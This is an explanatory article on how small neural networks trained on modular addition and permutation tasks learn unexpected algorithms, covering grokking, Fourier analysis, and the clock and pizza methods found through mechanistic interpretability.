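# Unexpected algorithms in small trained neural networks and how they were named

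## Background: the tasks, the networks and the mathematics

Small neural networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face or applying one reordering after another, have learned methods of calculation that nobody programmed into them and few people expected. Researchers found these methods by studying the inner workings of the trained networks, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They described the methods using trigonometry and group theory and named them Fourier multiplication, the clock, the pizza and the coset circuit.

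Researchers disagree about what this shows. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) took the method they proposed as evidence that what comes naturally to a network differs fundamentally from what comes naturally to a person, since the method takes advanced mathematics to understand but consists mostly of operations that networks perform easily. But a commenter on Becker-Kahn's *Short Remark on the Subjective Mathematical Naturalness* of the addition method called that method quite natural mathematically, and added that somebody had worked it out independently when asked how a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) might solve the problem. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a related question, whether networks trained on well-understood tasks reliably rediscover the algorithms people already know. The kind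 of algorithm a network learns also matters in practice because, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a general circuit inside a model can justify trusting the model on untested cases, while a store of memorised answers cannot.

### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine is two, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* lists ways a person might work this out, including adding and then subtracting twelve, remembering the answer, and picturing the hour hand turning. Each method would be easy to program, but the networks are given only example questions with their answers.

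Much of the research uses the modulus 113, a prime number. With this modulus, 60 + 70 gives 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. The whole task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, few enough to fit in a spreadsheet.

### A small network from input to answer

The network trained on this task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a good example for understanding the rest. It receives the two numbers as bare symbols. The number 5 is given as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the position for 5. This format doesn't show that 5 comes before 6 or is smaller than 90. The first layer replaces each symbol with its embedding, a list of 128 adjustable numbers that represents the symbol in the rest of the network.

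Next, attention gathers information from the different input positions into one place. It uses the inputs to compute a weight for each position, then adds up the weighted contributions.

The result goes to a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A final set of weights converts the 512 outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

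Some of the later studies leave attention out. Chughtai and colleagues, for instance, mostly used a network with one embedding for the left input, another for the right input, and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its whole calculation fits on one line:

logits(a, b) = U · ReLU(L[a] + R[b])

Here L[a] and R[b] are lists of numbers attached to the two inputs, and U is the final table of weights. Apart from the ReLU, the formula uses only weighted addition, which cannot solve the task by itself. The smallest case, addition modulo 2, shows why. The answer is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Without the ReLU, the score for answer 1 minus the score for answer 0 would be a number depending on a plus a number depending on b. Adding this difference over the two pairs of unequal inputs would give the same total as adding it over the two pairs of equal inputs, because both sums contain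 the same four numbers. But correct answers require the first total to be positive and the second negative. The bend in the ReLU therefore makes a solution possible, and much of the later argument is about what exactly the neurons do with it.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on the training examples. The logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. A loss of zero is perfect, and spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, a useful reference point for the experiments. Most of the studies add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero and so penalises solutions that need large weights.

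### Why researchers use tasks this small

In these tasks, the right answer for every input is known, and there are few enough inputs to try them all. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, treats this as the tasks' defining merit. Investigators can read every neuron on every possible input, so they can check a hypothesis about the inside of the network completely, whereas in larger models they can check it only on a sample. Training takes minutes in the smallest cases, so they can repeat it hundreds of times from different random starting points. The mathematics is also old and well understood, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives as one reason modular addition became a standard testbed.

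The inputs are also bare symbols. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to a Sudoku. The network is given part of a table of combinations and has to fill in the blanks, and it can learn a symbol's properties only from the symbols that appear with it. Any structure later found in the embeddings must have come from training, since the input format contains none.

These convenient setups have limits. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) had the full set of inputs, a small network and a well-studied problem, yet they still found the work hard and the result surprising, and they expect real models to be harder. Ootani repeated some experiments with networks of up to 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but the tables stayed at 100 entries. Certain quantities computed from the task alone still predicted how training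 would go. This doesn't establish whether the larger networks compute in the same way as the small ones, and Ootani doesn't claim that they do. The outcome of a single run can also depend on small numerical details. In Ootani's earlier work, changing the computer's rounding behaviour reversed the outcome for 16 to 19% of starting points, although the overall success rate stayed about the same.

### Grokking

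An oddity in their training first drew researchers to these networks. Researchers usually train a network on one part of the table and keep the rest as a test. A network can score perfectly on the training part by memorising it, while doing no better than chance on the test. Training would ordinarily stop there, but Power and colleagues continued and found that the test score could rise sharply to nearly perfect long after memorisation was complete. They called this grokking.

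Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network got almost all of the training half right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half for the first 100,000 steps, and the test score took close to a million steps to catch up. They switched weight decay off for this run to show how late the improvement can come. On a task with permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, reducing that share by one percentage point increased the median time before the test score caught up by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two scores rose more or less together. Weight decay helped more than most other adjustments and more than halved the data required. On one of their formulas, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did no more than memorise the training data within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table to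 train on.

After a network has memorised its training examples, its error on them is close to zero, yet it keeps changing until it can answer questions it has never seen. A look-up table and a general rule give identical answers on the training set, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out what is changing. Nanda described grokking as one of deep learning's most fascinating mysteries in his post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, but later judged that the work was mainly valuable for proving that one can recover "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network. In philosophy, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses modular addition as a clean test of whether a system can pass from memorising cases to a systematic grasp of their structure.

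Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the mathematical ones, which suggests that the delay depends a good deal on training conditions. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described the reason for the delay's length as an open question, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests that some of the rival explanations may describe different aspects of a single process.

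### Waves and the discrete Fourier transform

The descriptions of these networks use a small amount of mathematics, mostly about repeating patterns. A wave of frequency k gives each number x from 0 to p−1 the value cos(2πkx/p), and completes k full cycles as x runs through the numbers. For p = 6, the wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, and the wave of frequency 2 has the values 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½. The cosine and the matching sine, sin(2πkx/p), are the coordinates of a point on a circle, which moves k/p of a full turn each time x increases by one.

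Such a walk can put the numbers in an unfamiliar order. With p = 7 and k = 3, the order round the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Neighbours differ by 5 modulo 7 instead of by 1, but the order is as regular as on a clock face.

The discrete Fourier transform takes any list of p numbers and works out how much of each wave it contains. For a list f the formula is

F(k) = Σ f(x) · e^(−2πikx/p), summed over x from 0 to p−1,

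where the complex exponential is a compact way to handle the cosine and the sine at once. As an example, take the list 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0. It equals a constant 1 plus twice the cosine wave of frequency 2, as one can check from the values above, and the transform finds exactly those ingredients and no others. For p = 113 the ingredients are one constant and 56 pairs of waves, because the frequencies k and 113−k amount to the same thing. That makes 113 in all, as many as there are numbers in the list.

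The transform is a change of coordinates that neither adds nor loses information, and every list can be written as a mixture of waves. Finding waves in a network therefore means little unless a few frequencies account for nearly everything, since a random list would contain a little of every frequency. The same technique works on a quantity that depends on both inputs, such as a neuron's output on all 12,769 questions. That quantity is then a mixture of products, each of a wave in a and a wave in b.

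### Groups and cosets

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, meaning that where the brackets go makes no difference. The set must have an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 4, because 2 + 4 = 6, which counts as 0. The counting numbers do not form a group under ordinary addition, because adding a counting number can't undo adding 2.

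Permutations, the ways of rearranging a row of objects, also form groups. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and mathematicians call this group S5. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and here the order matters. For example, if four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the cards in the first and third positions and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3, but reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1. The full table for S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

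A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as {0, 3} in the numbers modulo 6. Adding a fixed number to all its elements gives a shifted copy called a coset. The cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, which are equal in size, do not overlap, and together cover the whole group. They allow coarse arithmetic, in which any number from {1, 4} plus any number from {2, 5} gives a number in {0, 3}. The even numbers {0, 2, 4} are another subgroup, with the odd numbers as their other coset. Two coarse answers can together determine an exact one, since the only even number in {1, 4} is 4.

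In S5, the permutations that leave the fifth object in its place form a subgroup of 24. Its five cosets can be formed in two ways, by sorting permutations according to either where object 5 ends up or which object ends up in place 5. These are called left and right cosets, and they usually differ in a group where order matters. Another important subgroup of S5 consists of the 60 even permutations, which can be built from an even number of swaps. The numbers modulo 113 have no subgroups apart from {0} and the whole group, because 113 is prime, so exact cosets are of no help there.

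### Representations and characters

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For the numbers modulo 6, one representation assigns to x the matrix that rotates the plane by 60x degrees. A rotation by 60 degrees followed by one of 120 degrees is a rotation by 180 degrees, which matches 1 + 2 = 3. The matrix for a rotation by θ has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so its entries are the cosine and sine waves from the previous pages. Rotating by 60kx degrees instead gives the representation for frequency k.

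Some representations can be split into smaller ones. For example, permutations of three objects can be represented by the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. These matrices all leave a vector with three equal coordinates unchanged, so that direction splits off, and a representation by 2 × 2 matrices remains. A representation that cannot be split is called irreducible. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The standard representation consists of the 4 × 4 matrices that remain after the constant direction is split off from the shuffles of five coordinates. The other four have sizes 4, 5, 5 and 6. A theorem guarantees that the squares of all seven sizes add up to the number of elements in the group, which is 120.

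The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a rotation by θ it is 2 cos θ, which reaches its maximum of 2 when θ is zero and the matrix is the identity. In the standard representation of S5 it is the number of objects left in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the identity and less for every other element. No element has a larger character than the identity, though in the sign representation all 60 even permutations have the same character as the identity. This makes the character useful for checking answers. If c is the correct result of combining a and b, then combining a, b and the inverse of c gives the identity, which has the largest possible character.

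### Testing an explanation

Nearly every study uses two measurements. The first, the fraction of variance explained, measures how closely a proposed formula reproduces a measured quantity. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four inputs, and the formula predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The squared deviations of the outputs from their mean of 3 sum to 20, and the squared errors of the formula sum to 2, so the fraction explained is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. A high score is some evidence for the formula, but the network may depend on the unexplained part, and a quite different formula may fit equally well.

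Ablation addresses the first of these. The researcher removes a part of the network, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures the change in loss. The part may be a neuron, a whole layer or a single frequency, which can be removed by taking a Fourier transform, deleting the frequency and transforming back. It is good practice to ablate in both directions. Removing the parts that are essential under the proposed explanation should ruin performance, and removing everything else should do little harm. Even then, the test shows only that the network depends on a part, not what the part computes. Stander and colleagues stress that more than one theory can fit the same observations. They recommend treating every proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tried to refute it with further experiments designed to break it in predictable ways.

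### Strong and weak universality

An explanation of how one network works may not apply to others. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar features (the quantities they represent internally) and similar circuits (the connected parts that compute with those features). Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that networks share common principles but implement them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. In modular addition, strong universality implies that two networks differing only in their random starting weights should use the same frequencies. Weak universality would hold if both used waves, even at different frequencies.

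If universality holds, findings from tiny networks should carry over to the large ones people use. If it fails, Chughtai and colleagues argue, researchers would do better to work on automated tools that interpret the large networks directly. Early results did not look promising for universality. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) observe that published accounts of permutation tasks and of modular addition had little in common, and that accounts of modular addition alone contradicted one another. Such a conflict can mean that the networks differ, that the researchers described the same thing in different terms, or that one of them was mistaken.

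## Reading one network closely: addition by rotation

In August 2022 two independent researchers, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a detailed post on how one small network adds on a clock face. An expanded paper with three more authors followed in January 2023. The network was the one-layer transformer described above, with 113 as the modulus. It takes three symbols as input (the two numbers and an equals sign) and outputs its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and Lieberum trained it on 30% of the 12,769 questions, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

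### From circles to a formula

Researchers saw a pattern in such networks before anyone could explain it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), an OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The team then plotted the network's embeddings in two dimensions and found that the numbers lay on a circle. Their paper did not explain what calculation the network used the circle for.

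Lieberum simplified the problem by reproducing grokking on modular subtraction and finding that a one-layer transformer was enough. He also noticed that the transformer's weights and neuron outputs varied periodically. Nanda led the work from there. In the recorded talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) said that the embeddings contained circles and that a map of one neuron's output for every pair of inputs showed a repeating pattern. Because everything looked periodic, he tried a Fourier transform. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable share in the embedding.

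Working out the algorithm from the waves took longer. On the podcast AXRP, Nanda recalled staring at the weights for a week and a half before he understood them, then spending another week or two refining his account. The algorithm now seems obvious to him, but he stressed that it had not been obvious in advance, and he had neither predicted it nor steered the network towards it. He did not think finding it took a stroke of luck, since a researcher at DeepMind had also found it independently.

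Nanda worked out the algorithm from the periodic patterns, so those patterns aren't an independent test of it. The measurements he and his colleagues made afterwards are stronger evidence because they could have contradicted the proposed formulas.

### The four steps

The algorithm treats each number as a rotation. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to a rotation by the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113. Rotating by one angle and then by another adds the two angles. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, which leave the rotation unchanged, so the algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder after division by 113.

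First, the embedding turns each input into the coordinates of a point on the circle:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)  and  b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

Second, attention and the hidden layer combine these four values into the coordinates for the sum, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Third, the output weights compare the sum with each possible answer c, using another identity:

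cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This amounts to rotating backwards by the candidate answer. If c is correct, the backward turn cancels the forward turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. For any other c, some rotation is left over and the cosine is smaller.

Fourth, the network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results to get the logit for c. The waves all peak at the right answer, but at a wrong answer some are high and others low, so they partly cancel.

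### An example with seven numbers

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and the 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), which is 0.62. The second gives 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is one seventh of a turn from the start, which is the position of the number 1.

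The third step gives each candidate a score that depends only on its distance from the right answer, counted around the clock face. The table shows the scores at frequency 1, the scores at frequency 2, and their sums.

| Candidate answer | Distance from 1 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
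| 4 or 5 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer. Adding frequency 2 raises this margin to 1.60. Doubling the weight of frequency 1 would have raised it only to 0.75, so most of the gain comes from frequency 2 giving low scores to the wrong answers that score highest at frequency 1. With frequency 3 as well, the right answer would score 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

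With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring points are only 3.2 degrees apart, and a single frequency gives the right answer a logit about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours'. When the network converts logits into probabilities, that difference makes the right answer just 0.15% more likely than a neighbour. To make it a thousand times as likely, the network would have to multiply all its logits by about 4,500, and weight decay penalises large weights.

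Nanda and colleagues use the frequencies they found in their network to show how combining several solves this problem. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both of these frequencies but well below zero at frequency 52. If all five of the network's frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, a margin more than a thousand times larger than with one frequency.

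### Where the multiplication happens

The sines and cosines are easy for the network, though they look like the difficult part to a person, because it never has to compute a sine in general. The embedding only has to store each wave's value at 113 points. The third and fourth steps are also simple, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold. In this sense, the method is reasonable "if you're built out of linear algebra", as Nanda told Quanta Magazine.

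The difficulty lies in the second step, which multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Weighted addition cannot do that. The network has two ways round the problem, and Nanda found one of them very surprising. If a neuron adds two waves and a constant and then applies the ReLU, the bend in the ReLU produces something close to a product. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives this approximation:

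ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·cos(wa) + 0.695·cos(wb) + 0.43·cos(wa)·cos(wb)

The last term is one of the products needed for the identities. The other terms are not needed and have to cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

Attention provides the other way, since it already multiplies the information it carries by a weight. The network has four attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for the input positions. In every head, the weight on the first number was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two heads also carried mainly waves of that same frequency, so multiplying that content by the weights gave products of waves. The other two had opposite patterns that nearly cancelled, and in effect just made the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay kept the embeddings small and that these two heads compensated.

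### Measuring the fit

The embedding contained six frequencies of noticeable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, which the researchers called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The first neuron they plotted repeated at frequency 42, and the first attention head at frequency 35.

They then tried to fit each neuron's output with a formula of nine terms at a single frequency: a constant, the sine and cosine of each input, and the four products of a sine or cosine of *a* with a sine or cosine of *b*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a formula explained more than 85% of the variance over all 12,769 questions. (McCracken and colleagues later found a simpler description for neurons in the first layer.) The neurons also fell into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for instance, affected the logits almost entirely through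 waves of that frequency.

A more demanding check tested whether the network uses the identities. The table of weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern corresponds to a particular weighted sum of the neurons. If the network uses the identities, the weighted sum for the cosine pattern should contain cos(wa)·cos(wb) and sin(wa)·sin(wb) in equal amounts with opposite signs. At frequency 14 the two amounts were 44.6 and −43.6. Across all ten sums, the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Periodicity alone would not force the amounts to match, so this result is stronger evidence for the algorithm than the circles and repeating patterns that first suggested it.

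The network produces 113 scores, called logits, for each of 12,769 questions, more than 1.4 million in all. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one adjustable weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the logits' variance.

### Taking parts away

The researchers then ran ablations, deleting or replacing parts of the calculation and measuring the loss again. The intact network had a loss of about 0.00000024 on questions it had not seen in training.

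| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neuron outputs | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than blind guessing, which gives a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one of the key frequencies also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not.

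The improvements should be interpreted more cautiously. The intact network already gives the right answer with near certainty, so cutting its tiny loss by 70% changes none of its answers in practice. The reduction does suggest that the material outside the key frequencies was mostly noise, since removing a second method that contributed to the answers should have made the network worse.

Nanda told AXRP that the deletion procedure was a rather weird thing to do and "reasonable to take issue with". The researchers ran all the questions through the network, recorded the results, and then deleted waves from the complete record. A wave in a and b exists only across many questions, so no single run of the network contains one. The objection applies mostly to treating the deletions as changes to a working network. It matters less for the match between the weights and the identities, which doesn't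 rely on deleting anything.

### How the algorithm grew during training

Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to track how the algorithm developed. They measured how well the network performed without those frequencies and with only those frequencies, and divided training into three phases. During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training questions), the network memorised its answers and did not use the key frequencies. From about 1,400 to 9,400, it formed the rotation circuit and increasingly relied on it, although it still performed poorly on the test questions. Between 9,400 and 14,000, it lost what remained of the memorised solution, which the researchers attribute to weight decay. Its test score rose sharply in this last phase, after it had already built most of the general method.

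### Other runs, other frequencies

The researchers repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used a different set of three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, again worse than guessing. These five networks support weak universality and count against the strong form.

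The team also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. They concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some variation of the algorithm. The fit was looser in some cases. One network trained on 80% of the questions had only two key frequencies, and the proposed waves explained 64% of the variance in its logits, although it answered almost perfectly. In networks with two layers, the waves explained 84% to 92%.

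Another group of networks was trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. Their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and the weakest fits explained little more than 70% of the variance in the logits. The researchers suspected that these networks needed longer training and that dropout encourages redundancy. That is plausible, but they did not analyze each of these networks as thoroughly as the first one, so "some variation" could cover more than one algorithm.

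Other work has built on this finding. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, for example, examines how and why one-layer transformers trained on this task learn Fourier features.

### What the name covers

The 2023 paper calls the algorithm Fourier multiplication. "Fourier" refers to the waves into which the network converts its inputs, and "multiplication" to the products of waves in the second step. The name can mislead, because the network does not multiply the numbers a and b. It also does not carry out a separate Fourier transform on each question, since the embedding looks up stored values. Zhong and colleagues later renamed the algorithm the clock, which emphasizes adding angles.

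Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and the evidence is strong for the route from the inputs to the right answer. But they could not explain everything in the network. The embedding included a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons hardly used. One group of neurons belonged to no frequency and gave a positive output on every question, so the ReLU never changed anything, and Nanda was not sure what purpose this served. He also could not say why training had settled on these frequencies, or why it had settled on five or six.

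With further training, the test loss rose slightly around epoch 43,000 while the training loss fell, and the network began to attend to the equals sign, which it had previously ignored. Nanda did not investigate this change, and analysed a version of the network saved before it happened. He also did not know how the network had stored its memorised answers before the rotation algorithm replaced them.

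### How Nanda later judged the work

In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview for The Inside View, Nanda said that of the algorithms found inside networks, he was most confident that the one for modular addition was really there. He also called it the prettiest. In a review of his own post, he wrote that he was proud of the work but that people often overrated it. He was much less interested in the algorithm itself and the findings about grokking than in the proof that such an analysis was possible.

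Nanda mainly doubted how widely the approach would apply. He described the techniques as "super specific to modular addition + Fourier stuff" and not very useful on real models. The Fourier transform had made the network readable because the network happened to compute with waves, but a researcher facing an unknown task doesn't start with such a tool. He also thought people underestimated how much harder a language model is to interpret, even one with a single layer. He considered research on small algorithmic tasks largely exhausted, and saw little value in showing again that networks trained on them could be understood.

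Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist, raised a broader version of this concern in Quanta Magazine. He said modular arithmetic is a tiny part of what networks now do, and warned that decoding one solution might not reveal the general principles that lead networks to generalise. Nanda still hoped the algorithm itself might appear in other networks. On AXRP, he mentioned suggestive evidence that a small transformer trained on ordinary decimal addition also relied on a few frequencies, and he wondered whether language models add in a similar way.

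## Comparing designs: the clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that both the attention heads and the bend in the ReLU could multiply waves in their network. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues examined what happens when attention cannot multiply them. They trained almost identical transformers, some with working attention and others without.

The task was addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 possible input pairs, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The two main networks each had one layer, embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. Model B closely resembled Nanda's network because it had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the inputs. In Model A, the researchers set every attention weight to 1, so attention only added the contributions of the two inputs, and the ReLU was the only step other than weighted addition.

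Both models learned to answer every question correctly, and the embeddings of both formed circles. The circles therefore could not show which method a network used. The researchers concluded that Model B used Fourier multiplication, which they renamed the clock, and that Model A used a method nobody had described before, which they called the pizza. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two models, but the rest of it matches this description.)

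### The two images

The clock stands for the rotation method described above. The network adds the angles of the two numbers, so all pairs with the same sum end at the same point on the clock's rim.

The pizza method works inside the circle, by finding the midpoint between the two points on the rim. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on the clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the straight line between 2 and 8.

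Each of the twelve answers has its own line through the centre. Cutting the disc halfway between neighbouring lines gives 24 slices, two opposite ones for each answer. The network finds the answer by determining which pair of slices contains the midpoint. The name fits because a pizza has toppings all over, while a clock has its numbers round the edge.

### Deriving the pizza

As before, w stands for 2πk/p, where k is the frequency of the circle. The school identities for adding two cosines or two sines give the midpoint of the points for a and b:

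midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The part in brackets is a point on the rim, at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front moves that point towards the centre or, if the factor is negative, through the centre to the other side. The midpoint's distance from the centre is therefore |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart a and b are.

To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes the difference between the two opposite slices, because directions half a turn apart become a full turn apart. The exact formula, cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, needs squares, which are a form of multiplication. But Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values come close:

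|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than 0.17. A network with ReLUs can easily produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, the network can therefore compute:

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin(w(a+b))

For example, take 1 + 3 on the 12-hour face, with the first coordinate pointing to 12 o'clock and the second to 3 o'clock. The two numbers are at (0.87, 0.50) and (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.43, 0.75). The formulas give −0.32 and 0.61, a point at 117 degrees. The nearest number is clearly 4, which is at 120 degrees, with its neighbours 30 degrees away on either side. The midpoint of 6 and 10 is (−0.25, −0.43), on the other side of the centre. The formulas again give 117 degrees, because the absolute values discard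 the signs.

The last step compares this result with each candidate answer c, just as in the clock. The two algorithms give these logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The pizza's logits are the clock's logits multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Trained networks use more terms than this simple recipe. In a related network without attention, the researchers found 44 neurons serving a single circle, so they identified the pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by an exact circuit. They also proved that any weighted sum of these waves that treats a and b alike must contain the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). The factor therefore comes from adding the two embeddings, whatever the later weights are.

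### Numbers on opposite sides

The pizza fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre. These pairs have different sums, but averaging the points removes the information needed to tell them apart. In the formula, the midpoint's distance from the centre is zero, so every candidate gets a logit of zero.

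With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. At frequency 1, the midpoint of two numbers 29 apart is 0.03 from the centre. The right answer's lead over the others then shrinks to 3% of its full size.

Using several circles helps because different frequencies put different numbers opposite each other. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers 26 apart are almost opposite on the circle of frequency 17, so their midpoint is close to the centre, but on the other two circles their midpoints are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre. Numbers 10 apart are almost opposite on the circle of frequency 3, and numbers 2 apart are almost opposite on the circle of frequency 44. The network adds up the logits from all three circles, so when one gives a weak signal, the others make up for it. Extra frequencies therefore matter more in the pizza than in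 the clock, where they only have to separate the right answer from similar wrong ones.

Model A also had three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of a main circle. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. If two numbers are half a turn apart on the main circle, they are a full turn apart at twice the frequency, so they sit together and their midpoint is on the rim. That midpoint is already at the angle of the sum, or directly opposite it, and needs no doubling. With w still referring to the main circle, the extra circle contributes:

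−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For opposite numbers, this supports the right answer at full strength. For numbers close together, it counts against the right answer, but the main circle is strong there. The three accompanying circles alone answered only 16.7% of questions correctly. Removing them from the finished network reduced its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%.

The accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In another network with constant attention, removing one after 600 passes through the training questions reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers conjecture that the main circles grow from frequencies that happened to have a good start, that the accompanying circles then form to compensate for their weaknesses, and that weight decay later shrinks the accompanying circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supports the first part of this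 conjecture by proving, for a simplified network, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the winner depends on the random starting weights.

### Two measures for telling them apart

To classify networks automatically, the researchers defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetry, relies on the clock multiplying the two embeddings while the pizza adds them. A gradient lists how much a logit would change if each number in an embedding changed slightly. The researchers computed the gradients for the embeddings of a and b, then measured how closely their directions matched. A score of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

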